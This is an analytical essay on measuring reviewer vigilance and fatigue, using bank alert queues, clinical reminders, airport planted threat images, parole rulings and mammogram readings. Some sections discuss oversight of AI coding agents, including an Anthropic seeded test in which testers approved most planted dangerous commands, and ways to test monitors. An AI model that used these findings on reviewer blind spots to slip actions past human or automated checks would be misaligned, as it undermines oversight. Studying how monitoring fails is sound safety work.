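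Anthropic published the 97% figure while arguing for automated checks in place of most permission requests, so it had a reason to interpret the figure as neglect. I think habit is a plausible explanation, mainly because most testers in a separate experiment approved a plainly dangerous command that the researchers had planted. The production figure alone would fit attentive users with a well-behaved agent almost as well. It also can't be used to measure fatigue, because it averages requests from throughout the day.

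### Reminders that doctors dismiss

Medical software has interrupted clinicians with warnings for much longer, and they dismiss most of them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites dismissal rates of 49% to 96% from earlier research. Unlike at the bank, the software checks the person's work, and the easy response is to reject its advice. The researchers tested whether people stop responding because they have too much to deal with or because they have seen the same message too often, a question that matters for any reviewer.

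The study used three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of clinics in and around New York. The software showed about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, usually when a clinician opened a patient's record. The typical clinician accepted 19% of them. The study also covered warnings about drug interactions and allergies, but clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of those, which left almost no room for the rate to fall.

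The number of patients or appointments a clinician had in a year made no detectable difference to the share of reminders they accepted. However, each additional reminder per appointment was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate. If that relationship is causal, going from three reminders per appointment to four would cut a typical clinician's rate from 19.4% to 13.6%, and the clinician would accept slightly fewer reminders in total.

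About a quarter of reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in this share. Clinicians who dismissed a reminder the first time dismissed 88% of its repeats. That could be habit, but the original reason may well still apply, for example when a patient continues to refuse a vaccine.

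Ancker and colleagues found no sign that clinicians gradually became desensitized to new reminders, but only six reminders had enough data for this test. Acceptance of one of them, for flu vaccination, peaked early and then dropped, probably because patients had got the vaccine elsewhere. In an experiment they cite, by contrast, the response rate to messages about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

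Clinicians can also have good reasons for dismissing a relevant message. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, one clinician said that when she opens a patient's chart with a specific goal, updating the resuscitation status "right then is not a priority". She might have responded differently to an alert that arrived at a better moment, however tired she was.

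Ancker and colleagues measured workload by counting appointments per year, but a part-time doctor with few appointments may be just as rushed on the days she works. They didn't compare the same clinician's responses at the beginning and end of a day, so the study can't show whether tired clinicians dismiss more alerts. They also didn't judge which dismissals were mistakes.

Ancker and colleagues mainly suggest showing clinicians the same reminder for the same patient less often. A bank could similarly avoid raising a new alert each time a customer pays an account that an analyst has already checked, at least while the amounts stay ordinary. The improvement may be modest. In one study they cite, pharmacists dismissed 93% of alerts before the irrelevant ones were withdrawn and 86% afterwards.

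## Testing reviewers with known errors

A bank needs cases whose right answers it knows to tell a careful reviewer from a careless one with the same override rate. It can plant such cases in the queue, have a second analyst decide the same alerts without seeing the first decision, or find out what happened after it closed past alerts.

### Planting errors in the queue

A seeded case is a case with a known right answer. An employer places it in the queue to test whether reviewers catch the error. The bank might take a payment that an analyst released in March and later learned was fraudulent, change the names and dates, attach the proposal "release" and send it to another analyst. Her decision would not move any money. If she overrides 45 of 50 such proposals, her detection rate on seeded errors is 90%.

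An analyst who overrode every proposal would score 100%, so the bank also needs to seed some correct proposals and count how many she rejects. With both rates, it can calculate her sensitivity and criterion.

A seeded test covers only the kinds of error that someone thought of planting. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A test without omissions would have made the systems look better. Reusing the bank's own past mistakes makes the planted errors more realistic but limits them to frauds that somebody eventually noticed.

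### Imaginary guns in real luggage

Airports have planted errors on a large scale for more than twenty years. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was about to show checkpoint staff fictional weapons at random. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, a supplier's page, describes a regulated British programme that the company has supported for over two decades. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea to a remark Broadbent made in 1964 about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

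The software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. If the screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the screen immediately shows whether the threat was planted. If it was, she examines the bag again without the added image. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who find too few of the planted threats.

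In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined whether scores on planted threat images separate good screeners from poor ones. They had results for about 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners, collected over four years at a European airport. They calculated the scores' reliability, which is the share of the variation between screeners that reflects real differences in ability rather than chance, such as who got the easy images. They consider a reliability of 0.7 enough for a first indication and recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the screener.

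Reliability rises with the number of planted images, following the Spearman–Brown formula:

new reliability = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

where *r* is the present reliability and *k* is how many times as many images the new test has. If 100 images give a reliability of 0.7, then 200 give 0.82 and 400 give 0.90. At the airport, a screener needed an average of 125 images for 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. The average screener saw 345 in half a year.

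These requirements roughly doubled over the four years because average scores rose towards the maximum, leaving smaller differences between screeners to measure. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had learned to recognise the images. The airport used two libraries, each with about 250 threats shown from four angles, and replaced at least a tenth of the images each year.

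Buser and colleagues also compared scores on planted images with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the items. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had about one and a half times the odds of finding a real item, roughly the difference between 79% and 85%. The scores are therefore related to real detection, but they overstate it, because screeners found planted threats more often than real ones. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found a modest correlation between scores and covert test results in one dataset and none in another.

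Some planted threats are probably easier to spot because they look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images. About a third had a visible fault, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat in a bag. A screener could score well by learning to spot the fault instead of the weapon. Similarly, a fraud analyst could learn to recognize seeded cases if every one involved an account with no activity since March.

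### Whether seeds keep reviewers alert

Seeding also changes the work it measures. Suppose one in a thousand of the system's proposals is wrong and the bank adds enough seeded errors to make up 2% of the queue. An analyst then sees about 21 wrong proposals in every thousand instead of one. Because people miss rare errors more often, she may catch more of the real errors than she would without seeding. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* describes a simulation of video surveillance in which people missed about 45% of threats when two occurred in two hours, and 25% when threats were more frequent.

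Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether seeds improve the detection of real targets. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. The researchers added 50 seeded displays to a separate block of 250 and showed the students the right answer after each seeded one. For about half of the students, every seeded display contained a T, and for the rest, half did. In this block, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays than in the block without seeds, and false alarms did not change significantly.

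The benefit was narrow, however. In the second experiment, people searched for either a T or an O. If all the seeds contained one letter, people became no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that this was because people looked first at shapes that resembled the more commonly seeded letter and examined no more of the display in total. A bank that seeded only stolen-card payments might improve its analysts' detection of stolen cards but not of a new kind of fraud.

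In the fourth experiment, only some participants got feedback telling them the right answers. Across both groups, seeding raised detection of the more commonly seeded letter from 70.5% to 78.9%, and feedback did not significantly change the size of the improvement. Becker and colleagues conclude that seeds work mainly by making people believe that targets are more common. They still recommend feedback, partly because without it, a seed that someone misses can't change that belief.

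Between a sixth and a quarter of the displays in these seeded blocks were seeds, a far higher share than at an airport, so seeding at lower rates may have less effect. The evidence from practice is encouraging but limited. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted planted images, compared with airports that had not. Screeners also said the images made the work more engaging. But Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only in tests may assume a bag is safe once the system confirms it contains no planted image. They recommend continuing covert tests as well.

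If the bank seeds its queue with known errors for only one month, it measures how well analysts work when errors are unusually common, and their detection rate may fall again once the seeding stops. The bank should therefore seed the queue all year or treat the results with caution.

### One dangerous command per session

The largest published seeded test of people who approve an AI agent's actions comes from Anthropic, which described it in August 2026 when it made automated checks the default in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each coding session, in an environment built for the study, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran,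 even if the tester approved it.

The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, the program that checks commands automatically, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often one stopped a command that the other allowed, so subtraction gives the rest of the table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
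| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

This is much stronger evidence of poor checking than the high approval rate in ordinary use, because the testers should have refused every planted command. The 13.6% may not apply elsewhere, since the testers were working on code that wasn't theirs and had little to lose if a command damaged it. Developers might read more carefully when their own files are at risk, or less carefully once they have used an agent for months without trouble.

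The comparison with the classifier is also incomplete because Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for either the people or the classifier in this experiment. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the result to justify making that product the default. Even so, a false alarm rate could not explain why people approved 910 dangerous commands.

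Testers refused about 17% of the commands planted early in a session but only about 5% of those planted after 50 or more prompts, which is the result most relevant to fatigue. The classifier's rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands were not simply harder to recognise. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the researchers randomised the position of the planted command, and each tester saw only one planted command, so nobody can compare the same person's responses early and late in a session.

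Differences between testers could produce both figures even if no tester's catch rate changed during the session. Suppose careful testers catch 20% of dangerous commands and hurried ones catch 5%. If 80% of the testers who met the command early were careful, that group would catch 17%. If only hurried testers worked through 50 prompts before they met it, the late group would catch 5%.

Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in the late group. With 100 people, a result of 5% would be compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%. Even if the fall is real, habit could have caused it as easily as fatigue. A better test would randomize where the planted command appears and give some testers a break just before it.

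Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) write in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that nobody has run, or at least published, a similar seeded test of the staff who review agents' work inside AI companies. They propose measuring the share of planted flaws that both the automated monitors and the human reviewers miss. They work at Apollo Research, which already tests such monitors for AI companies. As a precedent outside airports, they cite American clinical laboratories, which must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples. They expect seeded tests to overstate real detection, since people behave differently when they suspect a test.

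### A second reviewer who can't see the first decision

Blind second review doesn't require invented cases. A second analyst decides an alert without seeing the first analyst's decision, and a senior analyst investigates any disagreement. The first two analysts' agreement rate is easy to calculate but can mislead, because two analysts who approve everything always agree.

The errors they catch are more informative. Suppose the first analyst overrides 40 proposals that really were wrong, the second overrides 35, and 28 of these are the same. The first caught 28 of the 35 errors that the second found, which suggests a detection rate of 80%. The estimated number of errors in the queue, including those neither analyst caught, is

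40 × 35 ÷ 28 = 50

Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. The calculation assumes that an error one analyst misses is no harder than average for the other to catch. If the queue also contained 20 errors that neither analyst could recognise, their decisions would be the same, but the true total would be 70 and the first analyst's detection rate would be 57%.

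Anthropic's experiment can be used to check this assumption, because the researchers knew how many dangerous commands they had planted. If the tester and the classifier count as two reviewers, the formula gives 143 × 937 ÷ 137, or about 978 dangerous commands, but the true number was 1,053. The formula predicts that both would miss 35 commands, but both missed 110. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked and only 5% of those it allowed, so people also tended to miss the commands that the software missed.

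Two analysts from the same team may well share more blind spots than a person and a program do, because they have had the same training, have learned the same low base rate, and may use the same checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. The participants were confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault. A second person running those checks would probably agree with the first.

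Using different kinds of reviewers can catch more errors. Together, Litvak's AI systems found 93 of the 100 errors he had planted, while the best one alone found 71. He knew about the seven they all missed only because he had planted them. The bank would get the most from a second review by someone with different training or information, and it could add a few cases with planted errors to see what both reviewers miss.

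### Auditing closed cases

An audit examines what happened after a decision, so it can reveal real errors that nobody thought to plant. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies keep audit records for random samples of the research work their systems produce. For each piece of work, a company would record whether a person reviewed it, what defects emerged, how serious they were, and whether they were found during review, after review or once the work was in use. A defect that was present during review but found only later counts as one the reviewer missed.

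Sometimes a system's own malfunction provides the known errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines decisions by child-welfare call workers who had seen risk scores that the software had miscalculated. Their decisions matched the correct scores, which they had never seen, better than the displayed ones. Workers selected about 30% of the cases with the lowest displayed scores for further action, apparently because they used other information. The errors were real and nobody had warned the workers, so this was a more natural test than most that seed errors. A correct score is still only a prediction, however, so the study could show that workers resisted faulty scores but not whether their decisions were right for each child.

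Outcomes are harder to find at the bank, especially for refused payments. An audit based on complaints would therefore make an analyst who refused almost everything look more accurate than they were, and the complaints would arrive too late to show that someone needs a break.

The bank could instead have senior analysts investigate a random sample of closed alerts. This works better for false alarms than for misses. On the bank's example day, analysts overrode 70 proposals, 38 of them wrongly, so rechecking all 70 would find plenty of false alarms. The 900 approvals contained only 12 misses. To find 50 misses, the seniors would need to recheck about 3,750 approvals, which would take 375 hours at six minutes each. They would also overlook some, particularly if they made the same mistakes as the analysts.

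### How many seeded cases it takes

Seeds avoid the problem of unknown outcomes, but a bank usually has too few of them to judge one person. Suppose it wants to know whether an analyst's detection rate falls from 90% in the first half of her shift to 80% in the second. The number of seeded errors needed in each half is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁ × (1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

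where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two detection rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. For a fall from 90% to 80%, the result is

7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01 = 196

The bank therefore needs about 200 seeded errors in each half of the shift. An analyst who reviews 100 cases a day, 2% of them seeded errors, gets one in each half, so the comparison takes about 200 days, most of a working year. By then she is more experienced, the system has probably changed, and she may have learned what seeded errors look like.

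A team of ten collects the same evidence in about 20 working days. The table applies the formula to other falls, though the results are rough when there are few seeds.

| Fall in detection rate | Seeds needed in each half | Working days for one analyst | Working days for a team of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 50% | 17 | 17 | 2 |
| 90% to 70% | 59 | 59 | 6 |
| 90% to 80% | 196 | 196 | 20 |
| 90% to 85% | 682 | 682 | 68 |
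| 90% to 88% | 3,834 | 3,834 | 383 |

Some measured falls in detection are small, so tests need to be able to pick them up. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018) describes a study of planted images at airport checkpoints in which the share of threats detected fell by 2% after ten minutes of heavy work, then declined faster. Buser's *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (2023) reports a separate four-month field study in which detection declined with time on the task only when screeners were inspecting many images per minute. Airports can measure such effects because they collect hundreds of thousands of results a year. The bank's ten analysts would need about a year and a half to confirm a fall of two percentage points.

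Reviewers of AI agents produce even less data. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's staff manually review about 50 transcripts of agent activity a week. If 2% of those were seeded with known errors, collecting 200 seeded transcripts would take nearly four years.

The bank could collect evidence faster by seeding more errors. If 10% of alerts were fakes with seeded errors, one analyst would get five in each half of her shift, and the comparison would take about 40 working days. But errors would then be far more common than in the queue the bank wanted to study.

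Pooling a team's results works only if every analyst gets seeded errors in both the morning and the afternoon, and the bank assigns them at random so that the afternoon ones are no harder. Pooling can also hide a sharp drop in one person's performance. If nine analysts keep catching 90% of the seeded errors and the tenth falls to 40%, the team's average falls by only five percentage points, which would take about 68 working days to detect. The tenth analyst's own results would show the change in two or three weeks. However, if the bank tests all ten people separately, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will appear to have changed when nobody has.

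Within a month, a bank can learn whether its team catches clearly fewer errors late in a shift. In about five months, it can collect enough seeds to compare analysts with one another, if its seeds work as well as the airport's planted images. It can't use seeds to tell whether a particular analyst is tired on a given afternoon, because even an analyst whose detection rate stays at 90% all day will catch the morning seed and miss the afternoon one about twice a month.

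## Telling fatigue from other causes in work records

Seeded cases are scarce, but an analyst decides about a hundred alerts a day, and the bank logs when she opened and finished each one and what she decided. No single measure from that log can establish fatigue. Looking at utilisation, handling time and decision rates together rules out some explanations, but each common pattern still has at least two possible ones.

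| Pattern in the records | One explanation | A rival explanation | How the bank could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation is high, while handling time and overrides fall | Analysts are waving cases through | A better model makes fewer mistakes | Analysts who wave cases through also miss more seeded errors |
| Utilisation is high, while handling time and escalation rise | Analysts are overloaded | The cases have become harder | If only the case mix has changed, the figures for each type of alert stay the same |
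| Utilisation is low and analysts miss seeded cases | Analysts are not paying attention | The seeds are very hard, or analysts have lost skill | Inattentive analysts catch similar seeds when someone warns them to look |

Fatigue could contribute to all three patterns, since a tired analyst might skim, reread and escalate, or let her attention drift.

Two measures that change together may also be weaker evidence than they seem, because some measures are linked by arithmetic. As shown earlier, utilisation rises with handling time even if no extra alerts arrive. Mean handling time also depends on the mix of decisions. If approvals take 5 minutes and overrides take 15, a better model that cuts the override rate from 7% to 2% also cuts mean handling time from 5.7 minutes to 5.2. The bank would see the first pattern in the table even though every analyst worked as before.

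### The parole judges

A well-known study of parole hearings shows how easily decision records can mislead. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight Israeli judges made on 50 days. Each judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, with breaks for a late-morning snack and lunch that split the day into three sessions. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session and almost none by the end.

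Danziger and colleagues suggest that repeated decisions deplete judges mentally, so they increasingly choose the easier option of leaving things as they are. Refusals did seem easier, since they took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for favourable rulings, and their written verdicts were about half as long.

A decline in the share of favourable parole rulings looks like fatigue if it follows a stretch of work and disappears after a break. But the share measures only how often parole is granted. Nobody knows which prisoners should have got parole, so even a real decline would not show that the later rulings were worse.

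The argument also depends on how the cases were ordered. Danziger and colleagues explain that, with rare exceptions, the order depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and that lawyers waited where they couldn't follow the proceedings. The judge chose when to stop but didn't know the details of the next case. The fall in favourable rulings remained after the researchers allowed for the severity of the crime, time served, earlier prison terms and the availability of a rehabilitation programme.

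Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) reply in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* that the conclusion holds only if the order of cases was random, or at least unrelated to the timing of the breaks. They re-examined the data, added 227 decisions from 12 hearing days and interviewed lawyers and a parole judge, among others.

The order of cases can make the success rate fall during a session even if the judge stays equally alert. In a hypothetical session, eight prisoners with lawyers go first and 50% of them succeed, then four prisoners without lawyers go last and 10% of them succeed. The rate jumps back up when the next session begins. Real sessions varied in length, so averaging many of them would turn this sudden drop into a gradual decline. The main analysis did not control for whether a prisoner had a lawyer.

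A lawyer with several clients could produce a similar decline in favourable rulings by presenting the strongest case first. The original researchers and their critics disagreed about how many prisoners shared a lawyer, partly because the original researchers had left out cases that the prosecution and defence settled beforehand. The original researchers maintained that their new analyses still showed legally irrelevant factors affecting the rulings.

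Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, used simulations to argue that the size of the effect is overestimated. Favourable rulings take longer than unfavourable ones, which is enough to make the success rate fall during a session. In a simple example, every ruling takes exactly the average time for its kind, every prisoner has a 36% chance of success, and the judge starts a case only if it will fit into an hour-long session. Ten refusals and one favourable ruling take 59.5 minutes, but nine refusals and two favourable rulings take 61.6, which is too long. An eleventh ruling can therefore occur only in sessions with at most one favourable ruling. The success rate would drop from 36% to about 8% at the eleventh ruling, with no change in how the judge decides.

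The judge in this example knows how long the next case will take. The real judges had little information about this, so timing probably had a smaller effect on their figures. Later research on parole decisions found a similar but weaker pattern, which suggests that the original fall was not entirely an artefact. Still, a drop from 65% to nearly zero is a poor guide to how fatigue affects decisions. The same problem could easily arise at the bank. If analysts save their difficult alerts until after lunch, they will override and escalate less in the last half-hour of the morning, even if they are not tired.

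### Comparing each reviewer with herself

To look for fatigue in its own log, the bank should first count, for each decision, how many cases the analyst had decided since her last break. Most logs show gaps between decisions but not breaks. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, treated 20 minutes without a decision as a break, then repeated the analysis with limits of 10, 60, 180 and 480 minutes to see whether the choice affected the results. At a bank, a 20-minute gap could also be a meeting or a long call to a customer, so actual break times would be better.

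The bank should then compare each analyst's work with her own work at other times. Otherwise, the people still working late in a session may differ from those working at its start, as could have happened with the testers who approved an agent's commands. For example, if careless analysts take fewer breaks than careful ones, they decide most of the cases that come long after a break, and the team's detection rate is lower on those cases even if no analyst's own rate has fallen.

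Differences between people can easily be larger than the effect of a long session. In *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012) studied seven readers, the specialists who examine the images, at one English centre. Individual readers recalled between 3.6% and 5.9% of women for further tests. The researchers therefore compared each reader's first ten cases after a break of more than an hour with that reader's next ten. The recall rate was 2.3% higher in the first ten.

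Next, the bank should allow for difficulty and the hour of the day. For cases with known errors, it could fit a model such as

log odds of catching the error = reviewer's usual level + *a* × cases since the last break + *b* × difficulty + effect of the hour

The odds are the chance of catching the error divided by the chance of missing it. If *a* is −0.02, 40 cases without a break multiply the odds by *e*^(−0.8), or 0.45. An analyst who catches 90% of errors just after a break has odds of 9 to 1. After 40 more cases, her odds are about 4 to 1, so she catches 80% of errors if difficulty and time of day are held constant. The bank could fit a similar model to overrides, for which it has far more data than for known errors, but a drop in overrides need not mean that analysts are missing more errors.

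The measure of difficulty must come from information that existed before the analyst opened the alert, such as the amount, the type of payment or the system's score. If the bank measured difficulty by the time spent on each alert, an analyst who skimmed all afternoon would make her afternoon alerts appear easy. Adjusting for difficulty would then hide the skimming that the bank was looking for.

Adjustment also fails when two possible causes always change together. If every analyst starts at nine and takes her first break at one, her fortieth case always comes at about the same hour, and no calculation can separate the effect of the number of cases from that of the time of day. The parole study had a milder form of this problem, with a correlation of 0.72 between the number of cases since the last break and the minutes since then. When Danziger and colleagues included both, only the number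 of cases had a significant effect, but they warn that the correlation makes this hard to interpret. The bank would get clearer data if it staggered analysts' breaks.

The model can adjust only for differences that the bank has recorded. Random assignment balances the others, on average. When several alerts are equally urgent, the software can choose the next one at random, so that a difficult alert is as likely to arrive before lunch as after it. This works only if the analyst has to take the alert she gets, because she could restore the old bias by putting alerts back in the queue.

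### Reading mammograms in opposite orders

Breast screening in England has provided the largest test of these methods. Two readers examine each woman's mammograms, and each decides whether to recall her. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial with mammograms from nearly 1.2 million women, in more than 37,000 batches. For about half of the batches, both readers examined the mammograms in the same order, and for the rest they used opposite orders. If readers became less vigilant as they went along, opposite orders should have helped, because the mammograms one reader examined last would be the first the other examined.

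Having the two readers work in opposite orders made no detectable difference to cancer detection. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. In 30 of the 46 centres, the second reader's software did not hide the first reader's decision, which could have weakened the test, but the result was the same in the 16 centres where it did. The trial is good evidence against changing the order. It is much weaker evidence about long days, because a typical batch contained only 35 women and the researchers did not record breaks, working hours or how tired the readers felt.

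The 2024 study used the same data to follow readers through longer sessions, often several batches in a row. Their decisions changed considerably between the start of a session and the 200th woman's case.

| Women examined since the last break | Recall rate | Mean time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Start of session | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100 | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200 | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

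Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that by the 200th woman, breast screening readers were spending a quarter less time on each case and recalling 30% fewer women for further tests. Cancer detection did not change significantly, and the readers mainly stopped recalling women who did not have cancer. A bank that saw only that its analysts were speeding up and objecting less would probably suspect that they were approving cases without checking them properly.

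In the trial, the recall rate fell whether readers worked through a batch forward or backward, so the fall was not due to differences between the women at the start of the batch and those later in it. The rate also fell when the researchers compared only sessions of at least a given length, so the result did not come from fast readers choosing to work longer.

The readers' criterion had probably become stricter while their sensitivity *d′* stayed about the same. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that English readers start out recalling women with very slight signs, so a stricter criterion mostly removes false alarms. Reviewers who object less readily to begin with might lose more correct objections from the same change.

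That may have happened in Norway. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study of 148 Norwegian radiologists in which detected cancers fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases of a session, while false alarms fell by 19%. The English result is closer to this than it sounds. Its best estimate was that the odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 for every five additional women, a fall of about 4% over 100 women. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 21% over 200 women to a slight rise, so the English study rules out a very large fall in detection but not a modest one.

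The mammogram data also weaken one of the simplest tests for fatigue, which is whether a change disappears after rest. After a break of 20 minutes or more, readers slowed down and recalled more women again, though not quite as many as at the start of the day. Rest had partly reversed the change in their behaviour, even though overall accuracy had improved during the session. Without known answers, a bank could mistake this pattern for fatigue and recovery.

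### What the time of day can show

Some studies use only the time of day, which is a poor substitute for the number of cases reviewed since the last break. Diagnostic Imaging's *Reading Mammograms?* (2020) describes a much-cited example, in which 197 radiologists read test sets at conferences in Australia and New Zealand. Each set contained 40 normal and 20 abnormal mammograms. Specificity, the share of normal mammograms correctly cleared, varied with the time of day.

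| Time of reading | Specificity |
|---|---|
| 8 a.m. to 10 a.m. | 82.7% |
| 10 a.m. to noon | 71.7% |
| 2 p.m. to 4 p.m. | 81.4% |
| 4 p.m. to 6 p.m. | 74.0% |

The difference between early and late morning amounts to about four false alarms in a set of 40 normal mammograms. Radiologists' success at finding lesions did not change significantly.

This is weak evidence of fatigue. The early and late readers seem to have been different people, and the researchers had to adjust for a difference in how many in each group had completed specialist mammography training. A conference reading is also a poor guide to a working day. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers ruled out fatigue as a contributor because the sessions did not resemble an eight-hour shift. The late-morning readers raised more false alarms, whereas the English screening readers raised fewer as they worked.

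Averages may also hide opposite changes in different people. Alshabibi's doctoral thesis, *Factors Causing Variability When Reading Mammograms*, includes the conference study and a smaller experiment in which ten radiologists completed a test set without a break. Experienced readers improved in the last part of the set, while less experienced readers got worse. Ten people are too few for the result to be conclusive, but it is a good reason to look at each reviewer separately.

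Other studies of the time of day disagree even about the direction of the effect. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2020), in *Time of day and mammographic reader performance in a population-based breast cancer screening programme*, analysed 2.9 million readings from Norway and found that, as the day went on, radiologists detected a slightly smaller share of cancers but correctly cleared more healthy women. Allegretto, in *Time of day may increase odds of DBT recalls*, reports the opposite tendency for three-dimensional mammograms, with the odds of recall rising by 7% for each later hour. MDedge points out that the researchers in that study knew the hour but not how long each radiologist had been working. *Time of day does not affect radiologists' accuracy in Breast lesion Detection* (2011) found no significant effect.

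Studies of long shifts provide better evidence that tired readers make more mistakes. The review *Fatigue in radiology* describes research on ten trainee radiologists who worked for more than ten hours at a stretch. Senior colleagues later made major corrections to 2% of the reports from the last two hours, compared with 1% of earlier ones. The review also cites an analysis of 2.9 million examinations in which major discrepancies were more common in longer shifts, later in shifts and when radiologists had more work. Fatigue could explain these results, but patients may also differ near the end of a long shift, and fewer colleagues may be available to consult. A heavy workload can also cause errors through overload rather than fatigue.

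### Nine annotators out of 2,571

The way researchers choose examples can also make fatigue appear more common than it is. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) wanted examples of people whose reliability changes during a task. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, they report nine annotators who lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of a session, though all nine had passed the official attention checks.

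The nine came from a dataset in which 2,571 paid online workers each labelled 200 small pictures of things such as cats, ships and lorries. Mou and colleagues compared each worker's first 100 answers with the last 100 and selected the eighteen people whose accuracy had fallen by more than ten points. Nine of them had passed the checks. These nine are 0.35% of the workers, and they were selected because their accuracy fell so much.

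Some falls of this size happen by chance. A worker whose true accuracy stays at the average of 94.9% has about one chance in 2,700 of doing at least 11 points worse in the second half, so we would expect about one such fall among 2,571 workers with that accuracy. For a worker who is right only 80% of the time, the chance is about 3%. Chance could account for several of the 18 falls, depending on how many workers were that inaccurate. Counting the workers who improved by more than ten points would help show how much of the change was random.

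Mou and colleagues checked that other people remained accurate on the same pictures, so harder pictures do not explain the falls in accuracy. But one of the nine people dropped to about 15% accuracy for around 20 pictures, where random guessing among the ten categories would give 10%, and then recovered while still working. Someone who recovers without resting has probably had a lapse of attention or a distraction at home rather than fatigue.

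The same paper describes a more relevant set of records, 117,402 radiology reports that trainees wrote and senior staff then corrected. The similarity between the trainees' versions and the final reports fell as each day went on, rose somewhat around lunchtime and recovered less towards the end of the week. We would expect a partial recovery at midday if fatigue were the cause. But similarity also depends on wording, and a senior colleague might rewrite an accurate report for style. Mou and colleagues therefore use these records only to study when changes occur, not to measure diagnostic accuracy.

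### Watching for a change

The methods so far use months of past records. A bank may also want a warning soon after an analyst's behaviour changes. For this, it can use a control chart, which plots a measure each day and marks the limits that ordinary variation rarely crosses.

Take an analyst who decides 100 alerts a day. Normally, five of these are very short reviews, too quick for her to have read the relevant information. If each alert has the same 5% chance of a very short review, the standard deviation of the daily count is

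√(100 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 2.2

The usual upper limit is three standard deviations above the mean, here 5 + 6.5, or 11.5, so a day with 12 or more very short reviews would trigger an alarm. Because each day's count is checked separately, the chart would show a sudden collapse at once, but a modest change could go unnoticed for weeks.

A cumulative sum adds up small excesses from one day to the next. If the bank wants to notice a rise from five very short reviews a day to seven, it can use the midpoint, six, as its reference:

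today's total = the larger of 0 and (yesterday's total + today's count − 6)

The bank might set the alarm at a total of 10. Eight invented days show how it works.

| Day | Very short reviews | Cumulative total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 9 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 |
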